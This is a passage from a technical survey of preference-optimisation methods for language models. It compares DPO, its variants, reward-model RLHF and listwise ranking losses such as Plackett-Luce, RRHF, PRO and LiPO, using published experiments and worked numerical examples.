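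The same experiments add to Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' evidence that direct methods over-optimise. Chen and colleagues trained the Pythia model for one epoch of DPO and used GPT-4 to judge its responses to 500 training prompts. Early on, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough from their starting point, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on held-out pairs was also still improving, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop would have trained for too long. In a second set of runs, which varied the strength of the reference term in the loss, win rate and ranking accuracy moved together more closely when that term was stronger. The experiments covered only one small model and one dataset, but they show that a DPO policy can get better at telling two given responses apart while the responses it writes get worse.

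### Eight tuned losses on the same pairs

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss. IPO replaces the logistic function with a squared error, which is smallest when the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by exactly 0.5. SimPO drops the reference policy, scores each response by its average log-probability per token and requires a margin between the two scores. ORPO also drops the reference policy and extends the SFT loss with a term that compares the odds of the two responses. KTO trains on single responses marked as good or bad, so it does not need pairs.

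Papers that introduce such losses tend to report gains over DPO, often with different models, data and amounts of tuning. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) removed most of those differences by comparing eight losses on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written responses with automated judgements. They searched over beta and, for nearly every loss, the learning rate. Four of the losses are pairwise: DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise, meaning they push the chosen score up and the rejected score down in separate terms, though Cal-DPO also keeps a pairwise term. The best length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows.

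| Loss | Form | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% |

At 8B, the four pairwise losses beat the four pointwise losses by an average of 5.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and the worst pairwise loss beat the best pointwise one by more than 3. Of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four, this one gives the largest average gap. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one at 8B on the raw AlpacaEval win rate, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and with Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. At 3B, this held on only two of the four measures, and the average gap on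 length-controlled AlpacaEval was only half a point.

A mathematics test showed a similar pattern at different model sizes. On Qwen 2.5 14B, training with pairwise losses gave average scores of 31.5 to 32.8% across six benchmarks, compared with 30.8 to 31.0% for pointwise losses. On the 7B version, the two groups' scores overlapped. Because the answers were checked automatically, a judge's stylistic preference cannot explain the whole effect.

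Tuning mattered as much as the choice of loss. ORPO and ASFT normally combine SFT and preference training in one stage, with no beta. Running SFT first and then ORPO's preference term alone raised ORPO's score from 14.8% to 24.1%, just above DPO's 23.4% in that set-up. In the main 8B trial, adding and tuning a beta raised ORPO's score by another 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. Comparing the original versions would have wrongly suggested that DPO's loss was far better than ORPO's.

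Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the advantage of pairwise losses to how they treat the average score for a prompt. If A is preferred to B and their scores are 0.2 and 0.5, the simple pointwise loss −log σ(score of A) − log σ(−score of B) pushes A up with a strength of 0.45 and B down with a strength of 0.62. On balance it lowers the scores, even though both answers are good. DPO pushes A up and B down equally, with a strength of 0.57 each. The average can still drift as a side effect, as when both responses become less likely, but the DPO loss doesn't depend on it.

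On this account, pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to adjust levels that do not affect which response is better. This should matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because easy tasks leave capacity to spare and no loss does well on very hard ones. A small simulation supports the idea. When levels did not differ between prompts, all the losses were equally accurate. When they did differ, pairwise losses did better in networks with three hidden units, but this advantage disappeared in networks with more than four.

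The explanation is plausible but less certain than the result. It is easy to label the 3B chat task "very hard" and the 8B one "intermediate" after seeing the scores. The explanation also implies that pointwise losses should catch up again in much larger models, which the experiments did not test. For now, the result complicates the use of pointwise losses as the obvious remedy for falling probabilities. These losses act directly on the probability of the chosen response, but they produced worse policies in these trials.

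### Twenty losses on school mathematics

Li (2026) makes a broader but shallower comparison in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which presents a training framework called oxRL. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, changing only the loss. Li took the pairs from the model's own attempts at GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and tested accuracy on new problems of the same kind.

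DPO averaged 49.8%. The best variant, ORPO, reached 53.9%, and DPOP reached 53.6%. Neither lead was statistically significant after correction for 19 comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it did much worse, at 38.2%.

Li concludes that the choice of loss changes scores by only about one percentage point and that developers can safely use plain DPO. The advice is reasonable, but the evidence for so small an effect is weak. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so a variant that varied as much would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the corrected test. Leads of four points would have failed it but might well be real. Li also found that a fault had made the training code ignore the random seed, and reports that 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with identical training losses in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with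 the spread in their test scores. After fixing the fault, Li retrained a few methods three times each, and all three IPO runs (52.0 to 52.5%) beat all three DPO runs (48.2 to 49.6%).

SimPO's poor result probably reflects its settings. Li used each method's default values without tuning them, which for SimPO meant a beta of 0.1 and a required margin of 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a beta of 20 worked best for SimPO on Qwen mathematics. SimPO averages over tokens, so its scores for two responses might differ by 1 or less. At a beta of 0.1, the weight on such a pair stays near 0.6 however well the policy orders the two responses. The loss is then close to the unweighted one that Rafailov and colleagues found to damage the model.

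At 7B, where Li trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, the order reversed. SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%, IPO with 81.4% and KTO with 80.2%. This ranking depends on how strictly the test checks answer format. Under a more lenient check, DPO led with 85.0% and SimPO fell to 81.0%, behind IPO and KTO as well. The reversal was largely due to how reliably the models wrote their answers in the expected form, rather than to their mathematical ability.

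At 1.5B parameters, larger changes to training had clearer effects than changes to the shape of an offline loss. A version of GRPO scored 58.0%, compared with 49.1% for DPO in the corrected runs, though it used about eight times as many GPU-hours. Plain SFT on correct solutions also beat DPO, at 54.4%. These gaps did not carry over to other tests. Scores for five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

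The study has one author, and it uses one model family and only mathematical training data. It compared all 20 losses only at 1.5B parameters. Mathematical answers are right or wrong, so the results may not apply to preferences about helpfulness or tone, where the quality of the judgements matters more.

Taken with the tuned comparison, however, it suggests how large a gain from a new loss should be to be convincing. At 8B parameters, the four tuned pairwise losses scored within 1.4 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2, with a standard error of about 0.8 on each score. Tuning beta alone could move a score by several points. A gain of one or two points over DPO is therefore weak evidence that a listwise loss benefited from the additional responses, unless its developers tuned DPO just as carefully and trained it on pairs from the same lists.

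## When DPO and reward-model RLHF reach the same policy

People often call DPO and reward-model RLHF equivalent, because DPO's derivation starts from the RLHF objective and ends with a loss that has the same best policy. The derivation is sound, but it treats the policy as a table in which training can set the probability of every response separately. In a real network the responses share parameters, and the data are limited. The equivalence is therefore the conclusion of an argument with five premises:

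1. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with some true reward behind them.
2. The policy class contains the optimal policy. (The policy class is the set of policies that a network can represent by changing its parameters.)
3. The reward class, meaning the set of rewards that the reward model can represent, contains the true reward.
4. The comparisons are plentiful and cover the responses that matter.
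5. Both methods find the best solution to their own training problem.

When all five hold, the reward model recovers the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, reinforcement learning on that reward finds the optimal policy, and DPO finds the same policy directly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves this for unlimited data and exact optimisation.

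DPO and reward-model RLHF can also reach the same policy when that policy is wrong. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods share the same optima if the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class. Such a reward model is a policy in another form, and reinforcement learning only converts it back. The result holds however few comparisons there are and whichever responses they cover. With a reference policy, the proof also needs the best-fitting policy to lie in the policy class.

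### Choices that do not fit Bradley-Terry

Training returns a set of scores even when no single set explains people's choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that these are the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest, in KL divergence, to the real ones.

Even the closest fit can favour the response with the lower average reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the padded Moon answer B to the clear answer A by 2 points of reward, and the other 40% prefer A by 5 points. A's average reward is 0.8 points higher, but B wins 53% of the comparisons, so both a reward model and DPO would learn to favour B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows more generally that neither method can find the policy with the highest average reward if the labels don't identify who made them. DPO instead ranks responses by Borda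 count, roughly how often each would beat the others, and RLHF does much the same.

This is a good reason to doubt that the policy both methods reach is right, but it gives little reason to expect their policies to differ, since both fit the same preference model to the same choices.

### A policy class or reward class that is too small

DPO and reward-model RLHF reach different policies when the networks are limited in what they can represent. Shi and colleagues work out which method does better in each case, scoring each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. They prove these results assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

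| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimum** | Both reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum, RLHF may not |
| **Policy class does not contain it** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can win; they tie if the two classes match |

DPO has the advantage when the reward model is the weak part of RLHF, because DPO trains the policy directly on the preference labels. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy, as it was for the largest InstructGPT model.

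RLHF has the advantage when the policy class is too small but the reward-model class is not. RLHF then selects the available policy with the highest value of the objective, while DPO selects the one whose implicit reward best predicts people's choices, which can be a different policy. Shi and colleagues prove that sampling fresh pairs during DPO training does not always remove this disadvantage, even with a sampler designed to imitate the RLHF objective. But if the policy and reward-model classes match and both are too small, fresh sampling can make DPO better than RLHF.

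They also created these conditions in GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using another GPT-2 model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The DPO runs used freshly sampled pairs. As the theorems predict, RLHF beat DPO when the policy was weak, and DPO beat RLHF when the reward model was weak. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, probably because the reward model was weaker than the policy. These experiments show that the effects can occur in a real network, but a developer with a large modern model still has to find out which of the four cases applies.

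### How DPO can make a policy worse

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO chooses the reward closest to the true one from the implicit rewards its policy class can represent. The distance is the sum, over all pairs, of the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, weighted by the number of times each pair occurs in the data. If the policy class can represent the true reward, every term can be zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise the fit has to be wrong about some pairs, and it will tend to be wrong about the rare ones.

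Their counterexample has three responses and a policy with a single parameter, θ. Three of the Moon responses can fill the roles. Let the true rewards be 2 for A (clear), 1 for B (padded) and 0 for D (wrong), and let θ work like a dial for padding:

π(A) ∝ exp(−θ),  π(B) ∝ exp(θ),  π(D) ∝ 1

The reference policy has θ = 0, so it assigns each of the three responses a probability of one third. Nearly all comparisons in the data are between B and D, and B wins 73% of them, as the rewards imply. With β = 2, DPO matches that percentage by setting θ to 0.5.

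| Policy | A | B | D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 19% | 51% | 31% | 0.88 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 45% | 23% | 32% | 1.13 |

DPO correctly learns that B is better than D, but this policy can favour B only by increasing the padding, which makes the best response less likely. The resulting policy is worse than the one DPO started from. RLHF with an accurate reward can never end below the reference policy's average reward, because it can always keep the reference policy without penalty. If most of the comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have reduced the padding.

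Nothing else in the example causes the problem. The labels are unlimited and follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the optimisation is exact, and the reference policy gives all three responses the same probability.

This result may matter less for language models, which have billions of parameters rather than one. Gopalan and colleagues note that a preference dataset normally has far fewer pairs than the model has parameters. A large model can probably fit nearly any set of rewards on its training pairs, in which case the conflict would appear mainly in responses outside the data. The theorem shows that DPO can lower the average reward, but not how often this happens in large models.

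Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training response an extra adjustable score, so the policy alone does not have to fit the whole reward. They proved that, with a large beta, the ideal version of AuxDPO recovers the RLHF policy. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The trials included no RLHF run, so they do not show that AuxDPO got closer to the RLHF policy or that it worked for the reason given.

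### Responses that the data do not cover

Suppose the data for the Moon prompt compare only A and D. The DPO loss is the same whether the policy gives them 90% and 10%, or 0.9% and 0.1% with the other 99% on gibberish. The KL penalty in RLHF differs between these policies because it applies to whatever the policy generates. If the reward model's scores differ by at most R, the optimal RLHF policy changes the reference model's odds between any two responses by a factor of at most exp(R / beta). DPO has no such limit for responses that never appear in its data.

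*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO has a performance guarantee only under global coverage, which Raheja and Pochhi explain as the data representing the responses that any candidate policy might produce. For RLHF, covering the optimal policy's responses is enough. Global coverage is a very strong requirement for free text, since no dataset comes close to representing all possible answers.

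In DPO's defence, a training run starts at the reference policy and moves in small steps, so it does not pick at random among all the policies with a low loss. A reward model can also be wrong about responses outside its training data, which exposes RLHF to over-optimisation, and the bound of exp(R / beta) gives little protection when beta is small.

Coverage is also unlikely to explain the whole difference. Swamy and colleagues point out that adding an explicit KL penalty on sampled responses improves DPO, but not enough to match methods that train on fresh samples. In the padding example, DPO failed even though the reference policy covered every response.

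### Labels that all point one way

The premise that both methods find their best solution holds only if one exists. In many preference datasets, each pair is labeled once, so the chosen response wins every recorded comparison. The DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so it never reaches a minimum.

This bears on a claim by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO has a hidden assumption, which is that the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This holds only if, for every pair,

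log[π_ref(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] > −[r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)] / beta

where r is the true reward. If the reference policy leans too heavily towards the rejected response, the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward, and the optimal RLHF policy continues to lean that way. Yang and colleagues state as a theorem that the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if the inequality holds throughout the data.

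A small example suggests that the inequality does not correctly separate the cases where DPO and reward-model RLHF reach the same policy from the cases where they don't. The example has one prompt and two responses whose true rewards differ by 1, so 73% of people prefer the better one, and beta is 1. The last three columns give the probability of the better response under the optimal policy.

| Reference probability of the better response | Does the inequality hold? | RLHF with the true reward | DPO, better response wins 73% of labels | DPO, better response wins every label |
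|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 23% | 23% | approaches 100% |
| 50% | Yes | 73% | 73% | approaches 100% |

When every label points the same way, the two optima differ in the first row, at 23% and 100%, and also in the second, where the inequality holds. They agree in both rows when the labels reflect how people actually divide. Yang and colleagues come close to this in their appendix, where they grant that the algebra of DPO's derivation holds with or without their condition and attribute the difference to the loss, which always pushes the margin upwards.

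The comparison is also uneven, because RLHF gets the true reward while DPO gets labels that always favor the same response. A sufficiently flexible reward model trained on those labels would keep raising the better response's score, and the RLHF policy's probability of producing it would also approach 100%. In practice neither method reaches 100%, because training stops after about an epoch and similar pairs with conflicting labels limit the scores. The final policy then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which the equivalence argument doesn't cover.

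Yang and colleagues found that their condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a dataset built for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The reward differences averaged only about 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies that people would be almost indifferent between the two responses. The 45.5% therefore mostly reflects how often the reference policy gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, which Chen and colleagues had already found to be common.

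The practical worry about poor reference policies is better founded. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the rejected responses from 20 to 40% of the data, then used it as the reference policy for training on the rest. DPO reached length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 15 to 17%, compared with 24 to 28% for their own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss. They did not run RLHF from the same poor reference policy, and their formula implies that RLHF would also have kept some of that policy's bad preferences.

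### Why a reward model can need fewer comparisons

With limited data, DPO and reward-model RLHF can reach different policies even when the reward model and the policy network can both represent what they need to. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy generates the first token before the rest exists, so its probability for that token must reflect how the response is likely to continue.

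Suppose that responses have two words, that the true reward is 1 if the second word is "orbit" and 0 otherwise, and that beta is 1. The reference policy follows one opening word with "orbit" 90% of the time and another opening word with "orbit" 10% of the time. The reward ignores the opening word, but the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first opening against the second by about 2.2. A reward model needs to learn only the rule about "orbit", while DPO also needs to learn how that rule affects every earlier choice, which depends on the reference policy's probabilities.

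Shi and colleagues prove that, on an artificial two-token task, a reward model can learn more accurately than a DPO model from the same number of comparisons. The first token is represented by d features, of which only k affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log(d) / n, while the DPO model's error is at least about d / n, however it is fitted. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log(d) is about 69, so the reward model's error would be roughly 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

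The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The fast rate requires a fitting procedure that searches for a small set of relevant features, and this search is hard to compute at scale. A more practical procedure has a proved rate of the square root of k log(d) / n. The limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least around d², or a million comparisons in this example. At that size, the practical procedure's guarantee (about 0.008) is weaker than DPO's (about 0.001). The theorem therefore shows that a reward model can take advantage of a simple reward where DPO cannot, but it does not show that ordinary reward-model training does so.

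Shi and colleagues found some support for this in a small model. They trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, both as a reward model and with DPO. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both safety and general quality labels. They also cite a finding that a good reward model built on fixed features can rely on only 4 to 8% of them, which suggests that real preferences may be simple in the required sense.

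### When judging is easier than writing

In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, as in many others, training a reward model first gives a better policy than training the policy directly on preference comparisons. They find this puzzling because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and scoring new responses with it adds no human judgement.

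They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia, a family of small open language models. They trained both policies with the DPO loss to keep the reinforcement-learning algorithm from affecting the result. The first policy trained on the human comparisons. For the second, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting model, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and trained on pairs made of the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second policy's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the data. A round of this training also improved a policy that had already been through ordinary DPO.

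Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward model will find a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all policies. They prove that RLHF amounts to fitting the comparisons within that smaller set, if the policy class can represent the solutions. They rely on experiments, not the theorem, to support the claims that networks have this bias towards simple functions and that judging is simpler.

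A much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the size of the policy, which supports the idea that judging summaries is simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which is evidence against the explanation that fresh samples help merely by supplying more training examples. A round of training with the reward model still improved the DPO policy when every summary came from the SFT model, which suggests that the reward model's advantage doesn't depend on a wider variety of data.

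The most direct tests remove the supposed cause of the reward model's advantage, which is that summaries are easier to judge than to write. In one test, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge. Training with the reward model then improved on DPO by about one percentage point at most. The other test measured quality with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference summary. Judging by that measure requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Training with the reward model brought no improvement in this test, although a second epoch of DPO brought a small one, so the policy could still improve.

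These results fit the explanation, but other explanations would predict them too. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. A reward model also has no access to the reference summary for a new post, so it may have been too inaccurate to help, regardless of how hard the summaries were to write.

A competing account is based on how the two kinds of reward are computed. An implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of the particular tokens in a response, whereas a separate reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports theory and experiments in which implicit rewards relied more on superficial cues in the wording and therefore generalised worse. For instance, a paraphrase of the Moon answer A might get a much lower implicit reward despite having the same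 meaning. The paper also presents evidence against the claim that implicit rewards do badly because generating a response is harder than judging one.

In Swamy and colleagues' measurements, a separate reward model did best on held-out comparisons, followed by an implicit reward without a reference policy and then DPO's implicit reward. This ranking fits either account. The two accounts differ on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. If wording is the main problem, an accurate separate reward model should still help on those tasks. The ROUGE-L test cannot settle this, because it was probably not possible to train an accurate reward model for it.

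### What comparing more than two responses would change

A loss over three or more responses could relax the assumption that one set of scores explains everyone's choices. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices cannot reveal whether people's opinions of two responses are correlated, but that choices of the best of three can. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes a similar problem when groups of raters have different tastes. A "no preference" option might also help, because disagreement in forced choices can come from lasting differences between people, from raters who would have called a tie, or from both (*What Does Disagreement Mean?*, 2026).

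However, a Plackett-Luce loss still gives each response a single score, which limits how well it can use that information. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption about pairs and adds an assumption about lists. Suppose raters split evenly between answers A and B, and someone adds a near-copy of A. Plackett-Luce predicts that each of the three answers will be the first choice of a third of the raters. More plausibly, half would still choose B, and the other half would split between A and its copy.

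Listwise losses that use the implicit reward need no reward class, but they share DPO's other difficulties. The policy class may be too small, the policy has to learn how early tokens affect later ones, and the loss doesn't control the probability of responses outside the list.

Longer lists can nevertheless help with uneven data. In the padding example, DPO failed because nearly all the comparisons were between B and D. If people had ranked all three responses every time, each pair would have occurred equally often. Ordinary DPO, trained on all three pairs from each ranking, would then have raised the probability of the best response from 33% to 41%, close to RLHF's 45%.

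## Losses over a fully ranked list of responses

Applying DPO to every pair from a ranking treats the pairs as independent comparisons, although they all come from the same ranking. Four responses form six pairs, and six independent comparisons could have 64 outcomes. But four responses have only 24 possible orders, because ranking A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. A listwise loss can treat the whole order as a single observation, which requires a model that assigns a probability to each order.

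### The Plackett-Luce model and listwise DPO

The usual choice is the Plackett-Luce model, which Plackett and Luce introduced independently, as *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) notes. The model describes a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each stage, a response's chance of being picked is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the responses still in the list. With y₁ at the top of the ranking and y_K at the bottom,

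P(ranking | x) = Π exp(r(x, yₖ)) / [exp(r(x, yₖ)) + … + exp(r(x, y_K))], multiplied over k = 1, …, K − 1

With K = 2 there is only one choice to make, and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the listwise form of DPO in an appendix. They replaced each reward with the implicit reward plus beta × log Z(x). The second term multiplies every exponential for the prompt by the same factor, so it cancels within each fraction, just as it did for pairs. The loss is then

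L = −Σ log{exp(r̂ₖ) / [exp(r̂ₖ) + … + exp(r̂_K)]}, summed over k = 1, …, K − 1

where r̂ₖ is the implicit reward of the response in position k. For the Moon responses, with implicit rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.0 and −0.1, the three stages are as follows.

| Correct choice | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A from A, B, C and D | 25.6% | 1.363 |
| B from B, C and D | 46.4% | 0.768 |
| C from C and D | 52.5% | 0.644 |

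The total Plackett-Luce loss is 2.776, so the policy's implicit rewards give the correct ranking a probability of 6.2%. Before training, every ranking had a probability of 1/24 and the loss was 3.178. The DPO losses on the six pairs add up to 3.563, down from 4.159. This total is higher because the sum over pairs counts overlapping judgments several times, not because the fit is worse. The reversed pair A and B accounts for 24% of the sum over pairs, whereas the Plackett-Luce loss includes A's failure to rank first in its first stage, where A is compared with all three other responses at once.

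Rafailov and colleagues ran no experiments with this loss, but others have since used it. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026), for example, applies it to ranked chains of video captions.

### What a duplicate does to the model

As the earlier near-copy example showed, Plackett-Luce handles duplicates badly because it assumes that the odds of picking A over B never depend on what else is in the list. With only A and B, the policy's scores give A a 0.426 chance of coming first. If B appears twice, A's chance falls to 0.270.

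Duplicate responses can also distort training. Suppose raters rank A and two copies of B, split evenly between A and B, and always place the two copies next to each other. DPO on all pairs correctly learns that A beats B half the time, but the best-fitting Plackett-Luce scores give A only a 44% chance. This is because Plackett-Luce treats a ranking with both copies on top as two successive wins over A, but a ranking with A on top as one win over both copies. The error is modest here, but it could matter when all the responses come from one policy, which often writes nearly the same answer several times.

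*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes RCPO, a method that extends listwise DPO to several ranking models other than Plackett-Luce. These include Mallows models, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from a central ranking. Plackett-Luce remains the standard choice, and most experiments have tested it.

### RRHF and PRO in 2023

The first two list-based alternatives to PPO appeared within weeks of DPO. They were designed to avoid reinforcement learning, and neither uses a reference policy. Both score a response by its average log-probability per token and add an SFT term that trains the policy to imitate the best response in the list.

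RRHF came out in April 2023, a month before DPO. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, penalised every pair in which the worse response had the higher score, by the amount of its lead:

L = Σ max(0, score of worse response − score of better response), summed over all pairs

A correctly ordered pair adds nothing to the loss, however small the gap between its scores. If the implicit rewards of the Moon responses replaced RRHF's scores, only the pair A and B would add to the loss, by 0.3. The loss uses a list of responses but treats each pair separately, so it is pairwise.

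Yuan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each list had four responses sampled from the model and two from the dataset, all scored by a reward model. RRHF and PPO reached the same average reward, −1.03, and a different way of sampling the four responses raised RRHF's to −0.96. Human raters preferred RRHF's response in 27 comparisons and PPO's in 25, and called 48 ties. These results support the claim that the two methods performed about equally, but the PPO run used settings borrowed from another model, and more tuning might have improved it.

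RRHF's performance depended largely on the quality of the sampled responses. The trained policy's average reward came close to that of the best response in each training list, so Yuan and colleagues describe the method as learning from best-of-n sampling. Sampling new responses during training raised the average reward to 0.34, but the policy learned to write friendly, meaningless replies full of thanks. Adding a KL penalty largely fixed this, but it lowered the reward to −0.86 and made the reference policy necessary again.

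In June 2023, Song, Yu and colleagues introduced PRO in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. They arrived at the Plackett-Luce formula by extending a pairwise loss and noticed the resemblance afterwards. They also used a reward model's scores to give near-ties less effect. At each stage, the loss multiplies the push on a lower-ranked response by the difference between its reward and that of the response that should win. With the Moon labels as rewards, the multiplier at the first stage is 0.1 for B and 0.8 for D.

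They trained LLaMA 7B on the same Anthropic data, first on the original pairs and then on lists that added a third response from Alpaca or ChatGPT. They used one reward model to rank the longer lists and a different one to score the trained models' responses.

| Training lists | RLHF | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.9 | 52.8 | 52.3 | 55.4 |
| With a response from Alpaca | 57.3 | 59.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
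| With a response from ChatGPT | 58.7 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 68.0 |

PRO beat RLHF in all three trials and DPO in two, but little of its largest lead over RLHF came from the full ranking. When Song and colleagues kept only the first stage of the loss, which compares the best response with the rest, the score fell by 0.6 points on the Alpaca lists and 0.2 on the ChatGPT lists. Better responses made a much larger difference. Plain SFT on the top response in each list scored 57.7 with Alpaca's responses and 63.8 with ChatGPT's.

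Song and colleagues also extended the lists to five responses and generally found further gains, especially when the extra responses came from ChatGPT. Those experiments changed list length and response quality at the same time. The human evaluation was less encouraging than the reward scores. Raters compared responses from PRO, trained on the original pairs, with the dataset's preferred responses. PRO won 22.5% of the time, lost 21.25% and tied the rest.

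### Weighting pairs by label gap and position

LiPO-lambda takes its loss from learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, treated the prompt as the query, the responses as the documents and the implicit rewards as the ranking scores. They then adapted a loss meant to improve discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure that gives most credit for putting the best items near the top:

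DCG = Σ (2^label − 1) / log₂(1 + position)

where the position is the response's place when the policy's scores set the order. LiPO-lambda sums the DPO loss over all pairs but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight, which is the amount by which DCG would change if the two responses swapped places:

weight = |2^(label of i) − 2^(label of j)| × |1/log₂(1 + position of i) − 1/log₂(1 + position of j)|

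The policy currently orders the Moon responses B, A, C, D. For A and B, the first factor is 0.125 and the second is 0.369, which gives a weight of 0.046.

| Pair | Labels | DPO loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.854 | 0.046 |
| A over C | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.598 | 0.083 |
| A over D | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.554 | 0.159 |
| B over C | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.474 | 0.255 |
| B over D | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.381 |
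| C over D | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.011 |

A near-tie like A and B therefore counts little, even at the top of the list, as does a moderate gap at the bottom. The reversed pair's share of the loss drops from 24% to 8%. The weights also change during training, because they depend on where the policy currently places each response. Although the loss is a sum over pairs, this dependence on the rest of the list makes it listwise.

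A more direct approach is to use DCG itself as the loss, usually divided by its highest possible value to give normalised DCG, or NDCG. But NDCG depends only on the order of the responses, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The policy's order for the Moon responses has an NDCG of 0.97. Raising A's implicit reward from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves this unchanged, and it jumps to 1 only when A overtakes B.

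Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, avoided this problem by replacing the sorted order with a soft one, in which each response partly occupies every position. At their setting, the first position in the Moon list would be 42% B, 31% A, 17% C and 10% D, before a final rescaling. These shares change smoothly as the scores change, so the loss has a useful gradient. A closer approximation to the true NDCG tended to produce a worse policy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the closer versions have more flat regions with no gradient, and that they force apart good responses with almost equal labels.

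### Matching a target distribution

Like the DPO loss on a pair with a single label, the Plackett-Luce loss on a single ranking has no minimum. When each response has a graded label, a developer can instead set a target share for each response and stop when the policy matches it. The policy's share for a response is

pᵢ = exp(r̂ᵢ) / Σ exp(r̂ⱼ), with the sum over all K responses

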